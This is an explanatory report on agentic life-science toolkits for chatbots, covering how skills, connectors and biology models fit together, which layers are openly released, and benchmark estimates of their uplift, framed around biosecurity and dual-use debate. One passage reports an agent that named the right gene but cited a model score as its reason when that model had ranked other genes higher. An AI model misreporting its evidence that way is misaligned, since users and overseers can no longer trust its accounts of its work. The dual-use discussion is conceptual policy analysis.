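# Publishing agentic life-science toolkits for general-purpose chatbots: arguments, access controls and response commitments

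## What an agentic life-science toolkit is and how it works with a chatbot

An agentic life-science toolkit is a package of written instructions, connecting software and scripts that lets a general-purpose chatbot, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, search biological databases and run specialised biology models. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the chatbot finds the data, runs the right program and explains the result. Companies and academic groups have published such packages since late 2025, and many are free to download. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced its own in June and wrote that the new tools give agents the "context and know-how" for scientific computing.

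People disagree about whether to publish these packages freely, because some of the work they make easier could help someone cause harm. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what a package contains and what it only accesses from elsewhere.

### The five layers

A working system has five layers: the chatbot, the instructions, the biological model, the computers that run it, and the data. Different organisations often supply different layers, and a toolkit may contain only the instructions.

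A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. By itself, the model only produces text. It has no information later than its training data, and it cannot run software. Developers got round these limits by letting the model write requests to outside programs, or tools, and read the results. A request might be a database query, for example. An agent is a language model set up to do this repeatedly, planning a task, using tools and checking their results over many steps. A program called the harness runs this loop. It passes requests to the tools, provides a workspace for files and code, and asks the user for approval at important points. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI for Biologists*, a review of the field, that agentic systems are not themselves models, since they coordinate a language model, a user and many tools.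 Programmers use harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write software, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, observed in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that these harnesses can also run biology programs.

The instructions come mostly as skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as, at its simplest, a folder holding one text file that begins with a name and a short description. The harness first shows the agent only the names and descriptions, then loads a skill's full text when a task requires it. This lets an agent have many skills available without filling up the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Anthropic devised the format and then released it as an open standard. A growing number of other agent products now use it, according to the standard's own site, Agent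 Skills. For a biology model, the file covers the model's purpose, required inputs, optional settings, output file type and common ways that runs fail.

A connector is software that links the chatbot to an outside database or service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from late 2024. Cai and colleagues compare MCP to USB because a developer wraps a database or model once, and any compatible agent can then connect to it. Some connectors are read-only. For example, the ones that Anthropic supplies for public research databases in its Claude Science application let the chatbot look up records but not change them. Connectors give the chatbot access to these resources but not the competence to use them, which is why skills followed in 2025.

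A biological AI model is trained on biological data such as protein sequences, genomes or measurements of cells. AlphaFold, the best known, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns three-dimensional coordinates for the protein's atoms. Other models estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or generate new protein sequences. Each model has a narrow scope. For example, ESM2, a widely used protein model, has a vocabulary of 20 amino acids, so it cannot score a change in a DNA sequence. These models take in formatted data and return numbers, sequences or structure files, and none of them needs to hold a conversation.

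The user can reach that model through a hosted endpoint or download it and run it locally. A hosted endpoint runs the model on a provider's computers, and the user connects over the internet, usually with a key that identifies an account. The provider can log what the user sends and can cut off access. In NVIDIA's *Build an AI Scientist for Life Science Discovery*, the sample requests for the two options differ only in the address at the end. Running the model locally takes much more hardware, however. An NVIDIA tutorial for local structure prediction lists a high-end graphics processor and about 700 gigabytes of storage as requirements, with most of the storage used for a single database of sequences.

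Who can see a request depends on where each layer runs. If the biological model is local but the chatbot is Claude or ChatGPT, the chatbot's provider still handles the conversation. If the user has also replaced the chatbot with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the request may not reach any outside company. Anthropic warns that some structure-prediction skills send the user's protein sequences to a public server without routing them through Anthropic.

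The data layer consists largely of public collections that long predate chatbots. UniProt holds protein sequences. The Protein Data Bank, which began in 1971 with seven structures, now has more than 250,000. Developers train biological models on these collections, and agents consult them while working.

### A worked example: the structure of myoglobin

Suppose a student with a toolkit installed types, "Predict the structure of human myoglobin and tell me how far I can trust it." Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, was the first protein whose structure scientists worked out, using X-rays. It is a good example because anyone can check the answer.

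The chatbot first identifies the task by matching the request against the short descriptions of its skills. It picks a skill for a structure-prediction model such as OpenFold3 and loads the full instructions. A careful agent would also mention at this point that the Protein Data Bank already holds measured structures of myoglobin, so predicting one is only an exercise.

It then uses a connector to fetch the sequence from UniProt, a string of 154 letters, one for each amino acid. A novice might send only that string to the model. The skill can prevent this mistake because it includes guidance that the model works best with an alignment, a table of related sequences from many species lined up against the first. Alignments help because amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, and the model can detect this pattern. When NVIDIA tested a protein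 folded on its own, OpenFold3's average confidence fell from 82 to 36 on a scale of 100 without an alignment. The confidence of another model, Boltz-2, fell much less on the same protein, from 0.79 to 0.73 on a scale of 0 to 1. OpenFold3 still returned a structure in the run without an alignment, so a user who did not know to check the score might have accepted it.

Once the alignment is ready, the agent formats the request and sends it to the endpoint. The biological model then predicts the structure by computing a position for each atom, and attaches its confidence scores. The language model contributes nothing to that calculation. Without OpenFold3 or a similar model, a chatbot limited to general software could not produce a comparable prediction for an unfamiliar protein.

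The tool returns the scores and a file of coordinates, which viewing software turns into a picture. The chatbot describes these results in words, and its answer should include three cautions. First, the scores express the model's confidence and don't prove anything about the real molecule. NVIDIA's tutorial includes this warning in its prompts and leaves final confirmation to experiments. Second, myoglobin binds oxygen with a haem group, a small iron-containing molecule that isn't part of the amino-acid sequence, so a prediction from the sequence alone omits it. Third, myoglobin and its relatives are well represented in the training data, so a good result here is weak evidence of how the model would do on an obscure protein.

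A chatbot can also misreport the evidence for its answer, even when the answer is correct. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that had to identify the gene behind a DNA variant linked to cholesterol. It named the right gene and cited a biological model's score as its reason, but the model had scored two other genes higher. Someone relying on a toolkit for real work would need to open the output files as well as read the summary.

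### The same task by hand

A writer with a PhD in neuroscience tried using AlphaFold by hand for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published early in 2026. The writer typed a half-remembered protein name into AlphaFold's public web database and got back an accession code and the line "Average pLDDT: 88.19 (High)" (pLDDT is the confidence score from the myoglobin example). The result meant little to the writer, even with training in a neighbouring field. The article also said that an ordinary chatbot could not call up something like AlphaFold on request, which was out of date within months.

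Running a model is harder than looking up a finished prediction. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, explains why. The user must know which tool suits the task, work at a command line (typing commands instead of clicking buttons), prepare inputs in the right format, write custom scripts, interpret technical output and get several tools to work together. The software is also often awkward for reasons unrelated to biology. According to OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, many research tools began as code that small academic teams wrote to accompany a paper. Two similar packages may need quite different software environments. Each database has its own structure, and researchers ordinarily work with dozens of them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists*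 (2026).

For myoglobin, the student would have to find the right database entry, download the sequence, run an alignment search, install a folding model and its dependencies, write an input file and interpret the scores. A bioinformatician does this routinely, but a student in another subject could easily give up at the installation. With a toolkit, the agent carries out these steps, and the person only has to state the goal and judge the answer. Judging the answer is still difficult. Cai and colleagues cite independent evaluations in which agents proved brittle on realistic analysis tasks, so a user who cannot tell a sound result from a broken one is still at a disadvantage.

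### What a toolkit is not

Three other things often share an announcement with a toolkit, and it is easy to run them together.

A biological AI model consists of trained parameters, and training it takes data and computing power. A toolkit can be a few folders of text that describe how to call models other people trained. Some packages include both, so readers cannot tell from the word "toolkit" on a download page what a package contains.

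Training a chatbot specially for biology alters the language model itself, whereas a toolkit leaves the model unchanged and can be removed to restore the original chatbot. One training method is to write measurements out as text, for example by listing a cell's most active genes in order, and to continue the language model's training on those lists. Another is to give the language model a biological model's internal numerical summary of a DNA or protein sequence, both during training and whenever it answers a question. Cai and colleagues report that in a system called BioReason, adding summaries from the genome model Evo 2 raised the language model's accuracy in judging whether a DNA variant causes disease from 49% to 80%.

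An automated laboratory handles physical material, whereas the myoglobin request produced a computer file but no protein. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. An agent could in principle use a connector to send work to a cloud laboratory, and the Frontier Model Forum expects such links to lower practical barriers further. But the laboratory would be a separate service whose operator could refuse the job. According to Transformer's article, tasks such as protein synthesis are also still too complex to automate fully.

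### Dual-use, uplift and synthesis screening

Something is dual-use if it serves legitimate work and could also help someone cause harm. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards agency NIST, applies the term to synthetic DNA because it supports useful biotechnology and could also help someone engineer something dangerous. Much of biology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone does not show that a tool is too risky to publish.

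Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than without it. Its size depends on what the person would otherwise use. A chatbot with a toolkit may give a beginner a great deal of uplift over a search engine but very little over the same chatbot without the toolkit. For a decision about publishing the toolkit, the relevant comparison is usually with the chatbot alone, because people already have the chatbot.

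Synthesis screening happens later, when a digital design is made into physical DNA. Some companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with lists of sequences of concern and check who the customer is. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules that the White House issued on November 5, 2026, which take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and verify their customers. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals.

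### Why a package with no model in it can matter

The Frontier Model Forum says that AI can lower barriers without advancing biology, simply by reducing the expertise people need to use what exists. This is why a folder of instructions can be a concern even though the biological models and databases it refers to are often already public. If the models are free but few people can operate them, what most people lack is the knowledge of how to do so, and a skill contains that knowledge in a form an agent can follow.

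A harmless case from drug research suggests how much written instructions can do. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 of 15 chosen targets, an early step in making some medicines. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argued that Claude had coordinated specialist models that protein designers use every day, and had learned no new protein physics. It was guided by a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, which covered which tools to use and when, what tends to go wrong, how to filter the designs and which scores to trust. Horsman thought the prompt might be the most interesting part of the release.

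Instructions don't supply the computing time or laboratory work that the same case required. By Horsman's account, the main run used 12,500 hours on high-end processors, and testing the designs in a laboratory probably cost more than $100,000 on top. Instructions may also add less than they seem to if chatbots can already work out how to use the tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND, tested seven agents and found them capable of initial interactions with biological tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark for protein-design work, likewise suggests that leading language models lower barriers by retrieving information, identifying tools and using them directly. Both findings support the worry about agents in general, but they weaken the case that any one package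 of instructions is decisive, since a chatbot that can read a model's documentation unaided has less need of a skill file.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the risk that more people gain access to existing capabilities from the risk that experts gain capabilities nobody had before. A package without a trained model most obviously affects the first risk. It cannot make any individual model it calls more accurate, but it can chain several models together, with one proposing designs and another checking them. The Forum counts this kind of orchestration among the ways skilled users might go beyond what isolated tools allow. The risks of text-only packages can therefore differ greatly, depending on which models they call and how hard those models were to use before.

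## What has been released, and which parts are open

Publishers describe most of these packages as free or open, but the description rarely covers everything a user needs. A company may give away its instructions and still keep the chatbot on its own servers, so each of the five layers has to be assessed separately. A layer is open if anyone can download it, alter it, and run it without approval. Calling a whole toolkit an "open release" is therefore unclear unless the publisher names the layers that are open.

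### Approval, accounts and licences

Approval means that someone decides whether a particular person or organisation may have access. Signing up for a free account does not count, because the provider accepts anyone who fills in the form, and neither does paying for a subscription. Accounts still matter for safety, because the owner of a hosted service can police how people use it, which nobody can do with a downloaded file.

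Anyone who has a text file can edit it, but whether they may publish or sell the edited version depends on the licence. That matters a great deal to a drug company but hardly at all to someone planning harm, who is unlikely to worry about copyright. Where misuse is the concern, whether someone can edit a file matters more than whether the licence permits it.

For hardware, which can't be downloaded, openness depends on whether users can choose their own machine or must rely on the provider's. For data, it depends on whether anyone can read the records without an account. This section groups connectors with data because they provide access to it.

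### A year of releases

In October 2025, Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, which added six connectors and one skill to Claude. The connectors covered research articles, laboratory notebooks, scientific illustrations and genomic data. The skill contained instructions for checking the quality of data from single-cell RNA sequencing, a method that measures gene activity cell by cell. SourcePulse's *life-sciences*, a summary of Anthropic's public repository, lists newer skills for running standard sequencing pipelines and for converting the output of laboratory instruments into a common format. Anthropic's *Bio Research* plugin combines ten connectors and six analysis skills.

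On April 16, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised language model for approved organisations only, and a free Life Sciences Research plugin that anyone could install in Codex (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The plugin contains skills for more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. In June, OpenAI added a second free plugin, for analysing sequencing data (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*).

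Access to the restricted parts widened over the same months. OpenAI began with enterprise customers in the United States and opened applications to organisations worldwide in June. In October, its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic groups. Laboratories still have to apply and meet the eligibility rules.

NVIDIA released its BioNeMo Agent Toolkit on June 23, 2026. Its skills cover protein structure prediction, genomic analysis, drug screening and the design of proteins that bind to a chosen target. According to NVIDIA, more than 50 companies were using the toolkit at launch, and Anthropic and OpenAI were integrating it.

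A week later, Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced an application with more than 60 skills and connectors for paying subscribers. The application uses NVIDIA's free skills package to reach models such as OpenFold3.

Universities and small firms publish toolkits too. The Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School maintains ToolUniverse, and users can install its whole collection with one command. An earlier version offered 66 research workflows, and ToolUniverse's *AI Agent Skills* now lists more than 105 skills. ToolUniverse supports Claude Desktop, Codex, Gemini CLI and several other programs, so the skills are not tied to one company's chatbot.

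Biomni, from Stanford, is a complete biomedical agent rather than an add-on for an existing one. According to SourcePulse, its GitHub repository has about 4,000 stars, compared with about 600 for Anthropic's. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users, but they suggest that interest in these tools extends well beyond the large companies. CRISPR-GPT is an agent that helps researchers plan gene-editing experiments. Paper2Agent turns the code behind a research paper into tools that an agent can call. The company K-Dense publishes a collection of scientific skills.

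### Instructions are open almost everywhere

A published skill is a text file, so it passes the test more easily than anything else in the system. Its contents can be quite ordinary. OpenAI's *research-router-skill* (2026), part of the company's plugin, lists the steps for handling a broad research question: work out the goal, settle on standard names for the main subjects, choose the smallest useful set of other skills, gather evidence and write an answer. The agent should not hand over raw database records unless the user asks for them. Anyone can read these instructions, rewrite them or paste them into a different chatbot. An independent directory first listed the skill on April 20, four days after OpenAI's launch.

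OpenAI's launch post does not specify a licence for the plugin. According to SourcePulse's *bionemo-agent-toolkit*, a summary of the toolkit's repository, NVIDIA uses the Apache 2.0 licence for code and the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence for skills and documentation. Both licences let people use, change and sell the material for any purpose, as long as they credit the source or keep the required notices. NVIDIA cannot revoke these rights for anyone who follows the terms. Anthropic's Bio Research plugin also uses Apache 2.0, according to a catalogue entry, Scripps AI Enablement's *bio-research*.

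Copies of a skill last for technical reasons as well as legal ones. When someone imports skills from GitHub into Claude Science, the application stores its own copy. Anthropic says this copy does not update automatically and keeps working even if the original repository no longer offers the skill. An organisation on a Team or Enterprise plan can stop its members from adding their own skills, but skills they added earlier keep working. Deleting a skill therefore prevents new downloads from the publisher's own page but does not affect anyone who already has the file.

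Open instructions are also easy to combine. NVIDIA's collection has skills for single tools and longer skills that link several tools into a workflow. A user could take one of these, add a skill from ToolUniverse, and ask the chatbot to write a third that joins them. In Claude Science, users can ask Claude to turn a finished session into a new skill. The publisher of the original package has no way of knowing what people have built from it.

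### Connectors and data

A public repository of connectors may contain very little connecting software. Anthropic explained in the notes for its repository, *Life Sciences Marketplace for Claude Code*, that it would keep the index of plugins there in the long term, but not the connector servers. The user downloads an entry that points Claude to a service, and someone else runs that service and sets its terms. Judged by the three questions, the entry is open, but the service usually isn't.

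Of the six connectors in the original release, only the one for PubMed, an index of biomedical research, worked without an account. BioRender, Synapse and Wiley's Scholar Gateway required free accounts, while Benchling and 10x Genomics required paid or institutional ones. SourcePulse reports that Anthropic later removed the Benchling plugin because it could not work with each customer's separate Benchling web address.

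These restrictions have little to do with biosecurity. A Benchling account protects a company's private notebooks, and a Wiley account controls access to journal articles. Most public biological data is available without an account. In Claude Science, the built-in connectors to public databases need no account or key, apart from a free key for one literature search. Some of the databases forbid commercial use or ask for attribution, but nobody checks users before giving them the records.

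Agents can often use public databases without a connector. Anthropic tells users that many of these databases work anyway, because the code Claude writes can contact a website directly once the user allows it. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Buntz (2026), in *As OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, asked Codex to build a viewer for AlphaFold's predicted structures, which took about 11 minutes. The viewer runs in a web browser and requests structures directly from AlphaFold's public service, so it no longer needs the plugin or the chatbot. Removing a connector would make public data less convenient for an agent to use, but the data would still be public.

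### Biological models and the computers that run them

NVIDIA's release goes furthest at this layer because the company also publishes models. It lists a dozen of its own biology and chemistry models on GitHub, with training code and trained parameters, and calls them "completely free to use." The licences vary, so anyone planning to build a product needs to check each one. The skills also cover models from other groups, including OpenFold3 and Boltz-2.

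NVIDIA packages several of these models as microservices. Each comes in a container that bundles the model with the software it needs, which removes much of the installation work. The container can run on a workstation, a university cluster or a rented cloud machine. NVIDIA also hosts versions itself, which it intends for development and small tests.

In its guide to building an AI scientist, NVIDIA advises starting with the hosted version and moving a model to local hardware when speed, security or many repeated runs justify the effort. NVIDIA designed the skills to support both arrangements. However, it can log and stop only the requests sent to its own servers, and the heaviest users have the most reason to run models locally. In NVIDIA's tutorial for Claude Science, the user still enters an NVIDIA key while setting up a local run, but the predictions then run on the user's own graphics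 processor.

Claude Science is a closed application that relies heavily on open parts. It comes with skills for a dozen biology models and analysis packages. Anthropic supplies the application and its language model, and the user chooses whether to run the biology software on a laptop, on a laboratory's own cluster or through an account with the cloud company Modal.

OpenAI's research plugin depends less on running biological models. The starting workflows OpenAI lists are protein structure lookup, sequence search, literature review and finding public datasets, which mostly retrieve existing information. The sequencing plugin does more computation, but it processes a researcher's own data with established analysis software. For both plugins, the open part is mainly the instructions.

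Some developers of biological models have started to hold back what they would once have published. Buntz (2026), in *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners*, reported that Boltz, a laboratory known for open models, had put two new ones, BoltzMol-1 and BoltzProt-1, behind a pay-per-use service. This looks like a business decision, but it gives Boltz the same control over users as a safety restriction would. Boltz also said that plugins for agents such as Claude and Codex had become the main way its own chemists and protein engineers ran its models.

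### The chatbot

Companies keep the chatbot more closed than any other layer. Users cannot download Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, but they can use the ordinary versions without approval, though some features require a paid plan. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Life Sciences* lists a Pro or Max subscription as the access route for individuals. OpenAI lets all Codex users run its two plugins with its general models.

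GPT-Rosalind is the only chatbot layer in these releases that requires approval. Outsiders cannot get its specialised training, and OpenAI's own comparisons give some idea of how much that training adds. In June, OpenAI tested the updated model against GPT-5.5, its general model at the time. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% against GPT-5.5's 25.1% on medicinal chemistry, and 21.6% against 20.4% on genomics. The gap was wider on questions about laboratory work, at 63.2% against 55.8%.

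On these tasks, someone without approval could come fairly close to the restricted model's performance by using the free plugins with the general model. However, the tests measure useful research, not how either model responds to harmful requests, so they can't show how much risk the restriction removes. OpenAI has also moved on to GPT-Rosalind-6, so the gap may have changed.

Buntz's launch-day test is a small example of the same point. Buntz had no access to GPT-Rosalind and used the plugin with GPT-5.4. Codex produced the structure viewer and, in about seven minutes, an interactive map of PubMed results. Neither task involved difficult biology, but Buntz estimated that both would have taken a person hours.

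A closed chatbot limits what people can do only if they cannot replace it. NVIDIA's skills work with any harness, and its toolkit includes Nemotron, a family of open models that can do the reasoning. It is less clear how well a system built on a Nemotron model would work. NVIDIA measured its skills with GPT-5.5 and expects similar results from other models, but has published no figures for an open-weight chatbot in those tests.

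### What the publishers said about misuse

In its April announcement, OpenAI gave "maintaining strong safeguards against biological misuse" as one reason for limiting the GPT-Rosalind model to approved organisations. In the same passage, it said it was releasing the plugin and a set of connectors more widely so that researchers could get more from its general models. It did not discuss whether the plugin might help someone misuse those models.

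The later safety documents follow the same division. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, has chapters on biological and chemical evaluations, trust-based access and safeguards, all for the restricted model. OpenAI's *Rosalind* product page applies the eligibility review to GPT-Rosalind's programming interface. OpenAI restricted the model but opened another part of the package, though a reader who saw only the launch post might assume that all of it was restricted.

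NVIDIA did not mention biosecurity or misuse in its press release. The omission shows only that NVIDIA did not make biosecurity part of its public case for the toolkit. Press releases are sales documents, and companies often deal with misuse in a model's documentation, its licence or the terms of a hosted service.

According to Buntz, Kimberly Powell, NVIDIA's vice president of healthcare, promised developers "customizable governance" at the press conference and described the harness as the part that enforces rules about what an agent may do. Powell added that NVIDIA was not building agents. By this description, whoever builds or chooses the harness sets the limits. The package includes NVIDIA's OpenShell, a controlled environment for running agents. That suits a pharmaceutical company that wants to restrict its own staff, but it doesn't restrict a person who picks a harness with no rules,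 because the skills work there too.

Anthropic's launch posts for Claude for Life Sciences and Claude Science contain no statement on biological misuse either. Claude Science has a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations, asks before it uses new computing resources, and records how Claude made each figure. Anthropic presents these features as ways to make research reproducible and keep the scientist in charge, and they were not built to identify dangerous projects. Both products run on Claude, so whatever safeguards Anthropic applies to its models also apply to them. Those safeguards do not apply when someone copies a skill from the public repository and gives it to another company's chatbot.

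### Layer by layer

In this table, "open" means that anyone can download, alter and run the component without approval. For computers, the entry shows where the work can run.

| Layer | OpenAI's free plugins | GPT-Rosalind | NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit | Claude for Life Sciences | Claude Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | April and June 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
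| Chatbot | Closed; general models need no approval | Closed; approval required | User's choice, including open models | Closed; paid plan for individuals | Closed; paid plan |
| Instructions | Open in practice; no licence named at launch | Can use the free plugins | Open; Creative Commons licence for skills, Apache 2.0 for code | Public skills; Apache 2.0 for the Bio Research plugin | Built-in skills, plus any the user imports |
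| Connectors and data | Mostly public sources | Same sources through the plugins | Depends on the skill; outside data has its own terms | Public index; most services need an account | Public databases, mostly without an account |
| Biological models | Mostly lookups and standard analysis software | Same tools through the plugins | Many open; licences vary | Mostly analysis software | Skills for outside models |
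| Computers | OpenAI's for the chatbot | OpenAI's for the chatbot | NVIDIA's servers or the user's own | Anthropic's for the chatbot; some analysis on the user's own | Anthropic's for the chatbot; the user's own or rented machines for analysis |
| Misuse statement at launch | None specific to the plugins | Yes, as a reason for limiting access | None in the press release | None in the launch post | None in the launch post |

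## How much a toolkit adds to what a chatbot can already do

A toolkit's own contribution is what it adds to a chatbot that people already have. A subtraction puts a number on it:

*toolkit uplift = chance of success with the chatbot and the toolkit − chance of success with the same chatbot and the same public parts, unpackaged*

A toolkit's uplift is the difference between a user's success rate with a chatbot and the toolkit, and the same user's success rate with the chatbot and only the public databases, biological models and documentation that the toolkit draws on. The task and the time allowed also stay the same. If a student completes a task 70% of the time with the toolkit and 60% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, even if the student would have had no chance with a search engine alone.

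Estimates of how much a toolkit adds depend heavily on the baseline. Comparing a novice who has a chatbot and a toolkit with a novice who has a textbook attributes the chatbot's contribution to the toolkit. Comparing the same novice with a trained bioinformatician can make the toolkit look trivial. Packages that include a newly released biological model need a different baseline, because nobody had that model before and its whole effect counts as part of the release.

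Some people argue that packaging public components into a toolkit is harmless, however much the toolkit adds to what a chatbot can already do. Researchers can measure how much it adds without settling that dispute.

### NVIDIA's tests of its own skills

NVIDIA tested an agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, on ordinary scientific computing tasks with and without the company's skills. It divided each task into steps, such as choosing a suitable model or sending a valid request, and counted how many the agent got right. With the skills, the agent got about twice as many steps right per token.

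That figure measures efficiency, so it can double while the chance of success stays the same. If an agent passes eight checks out of ten using 100,000 tokens, then passes the same eight using 50,000, its score doubles and its bill roughly halves, but the toolkit uplift is zero.

NVIDIA's later tutorial for Claude Science reports success separately. It says that on internal benchmarks the skills raised task correctness from 60% to 100%, at face value an uplift of 40 percentage points, and roughly doubled token efficiency. Launch reports put the starting figure at 57.1%. If both results come from the same runs, most of the efficiency gain came from more tasks being done correctly, since 100 is 1.67 times 60, and token use would have fallen by only about a sixth.

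NVIDIA's two posts don't state how many tasks the benchmark contained, how often the company ran each one, or whether the agent without skills could consult the documentation. The last omission is the most serious, because the 40-point difference measures what the toolkit adds only if the agent without skills had access to the same public components. NVIDIA was also testing its own product, and a perfect score suggests that the tasks were not very hard for an agent with the right instructions.

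### The same skills against pasted documentation

A second test comes much closer to the definition. K-Dense's *Benchmarking NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit Skills for NIM microservices* reports about 830 trials that the company ran in June 2026 on ten of NVIDIA's skills, using three Claude models of different strengths. In each trial, the agent received no help, the one relevant page of documentation, or the skills. A trial succeeded if the agent reached the right service and produced a valid output file.

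| Claude model | No help | Right document pasted in | Skills | Skills minus no help | Skills minus document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (strongest) | 90% | 100% | 96% | +6 points | −4 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 100% | +22 points | +4 points |
| Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | 38% | 92% | 86% | +48 points | −6 points |

Haiku scored 48 points higher or 6 points lower with the same skills, depending on the baseline. K-Dense ran each case only five times per model and condition, so gaps of 4 or 6 points mean very little, and the skills did about as well as the right document.

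A real user might not know which document to pick, so K-Dense ran the two hardest cases with all ten documents pasted in at once. With every model, these runs again succeeded as often as runs with the skills, but they cost 39% to 60% more.

The skills did better on longer work. K-Dense asked the agents to complete a four-stage search for possible drug molecules, passing the output of each tool to the next. Opus finished all five runs with or without help. Sonnet finished five runs with the skills, three with all the documents pasted in and none unaided. Haiku finished five with the skills and one in each of the other conditions. The uplift over the pasted documents was zero for Opus, 40 percentage points for Sonnet and 80 for Haiku. With only five runs per condition, Sonnet's difference could easily be luck, though Haiku's is less likely to be.

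Much of the benefit came from very little text. The web address for one service, OpenFold2, is hard to guess from its name, and Opus completed that task in only one of five attempts without the skill. With the skill, it succeeded every time, even after K-Dense removed the detailed reference files and left only the main instructions. A patient user could have found the address in the documentation. The skills did not affect the accuracy of the predictions, because the same biological models produced them in every condition.

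K-Dense sells scientific skills, so it had a commercial reason to find large gains, which makes its less flattering results more believable. It checked whether the agents produced valid files, but not whether they drew sound biological conclusions from them.

### Whether the gap shrinks as chatbots improve

A toolkit can be expected to add less as chatbots improve, because there is less room for improvement. If a chatbot succeeds 90% of the time unaided, a toolkit can add at most 10 points. K-Dense's gains over no help fit this pattern, falling from 48 points to 6 as the model got stronger. Published skills may also end up in the training data of later chatbots, which would raise the unaided score and make a toolkit look less useful than it was when it came out.

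*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test. It ran 87 tasks from eight fields on 18 combinations of model and harness, each with and without skills that people had written or selected for the subject. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest on the 14 natural science tasks, where the rate rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. Even a strong combination, Codex with GPT-5.5, improved from 46.8% to 66.5%. The weakest model gained the least, rising from 16.0% to 20.1%, perhaps because it could not make good use of the instructions. Toolkits may therefore help mid-level models most, because those models can follow a skill but still need it.

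Two features of the benchmark probably inflate the gains. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and they gave agents skills suited to each task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents attempted the same benchmark but had to find useful skills in a large collection. The gains shrank as the conditions became more realistic.

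Some skills reduce a model's performance. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic skills, drew on an earlier version of SkillsBench in which performance fell on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39.3 points, occurred where the model was already doing well and the skill gave conflicting guidance. Publishers and people worried about misuse therefore cannot assume that more instructions will always improve performance.

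Withholding a toolkit would achieve little if chatbots could write equally good skills for themselves, but in these tests they could not. When Li and colleagues asked agents to write and then use their own skills, success fell 8 to 12 points below the unaided level. Human-curated skills added 18 to 25 points on the same three set-ups. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) covered 56 data-science tasks and also found no significant benefit from machine-written skills. These results don't settle whether agents could rebuild a biological tool that its developer has withheld, which is a much bigger job than writing a skill.

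The results with open-weight models may matter most for misuse, because no provider supervises those models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 succeeded on 32.7% of tasks unaided and 58.4% with instructions supplied as skills. On this benchmark, that was higher than the best unaided result from any model, which was 51.5% from the closed model GPT-5.5. Even if toolkits eventually add nothing to the best closed chatbots, they could still add a good deal to open-weight models.

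### Why gains on ordinary tasks do not carry over to misuse

The tests behind NVIDIA's 40 points counted correct use of software, so the figure does not represent a 40-point rise in anyone's chance of causing harm. A harmful project would also need materials and laboratory work, and the person would have to succeed at every stage.

An invented example shows how much the other stages matter. If a toolkit raises the chance of completing the computer work from 60% to 100%, and the chance of completing everything else is 1%, the overall chance rises from 0.6% to 1%. If the computer work was instead the main obstacle, and the toolkit raises the chance of completing it from 2% to 50%, the overall chance becomes 25 times as high. A benchmark of ordinary tasks cannot show which case is closer to the truth, so NVIDIA's figure could overstate or understate the effect on misuse.

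How much a toolkit adds also depends on whether the chatbot refuses the request. A closed chatbot will help someone predict the structure of myoglobin, but it may refuse a dual-use request. If it refuses both with and without the toolkit, the toolkit adds nothing for that request. If an open-weight model complies in both cases, the toolkit's contribution depends on how well the model can use the tools.

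Even a laboratory result would not convert directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future trial in which language models made novices five times as successful. They associated that fivefold gain with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. According to Transformer, Anthropic wrote when it released Claude Opus 4.6 that it was "not sure" how uplift on an evaluation translates into the real world.

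### Chatbots compared with the internet

The best-known biosecurity studies measure how much a chatbot adds by comparing people who have one with people who have only the internet. They don't measure how much a toolkit would add for people who already have a chatbot.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between using chatbots and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most completed a single coding task in one of the two conditions. The chatbots included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

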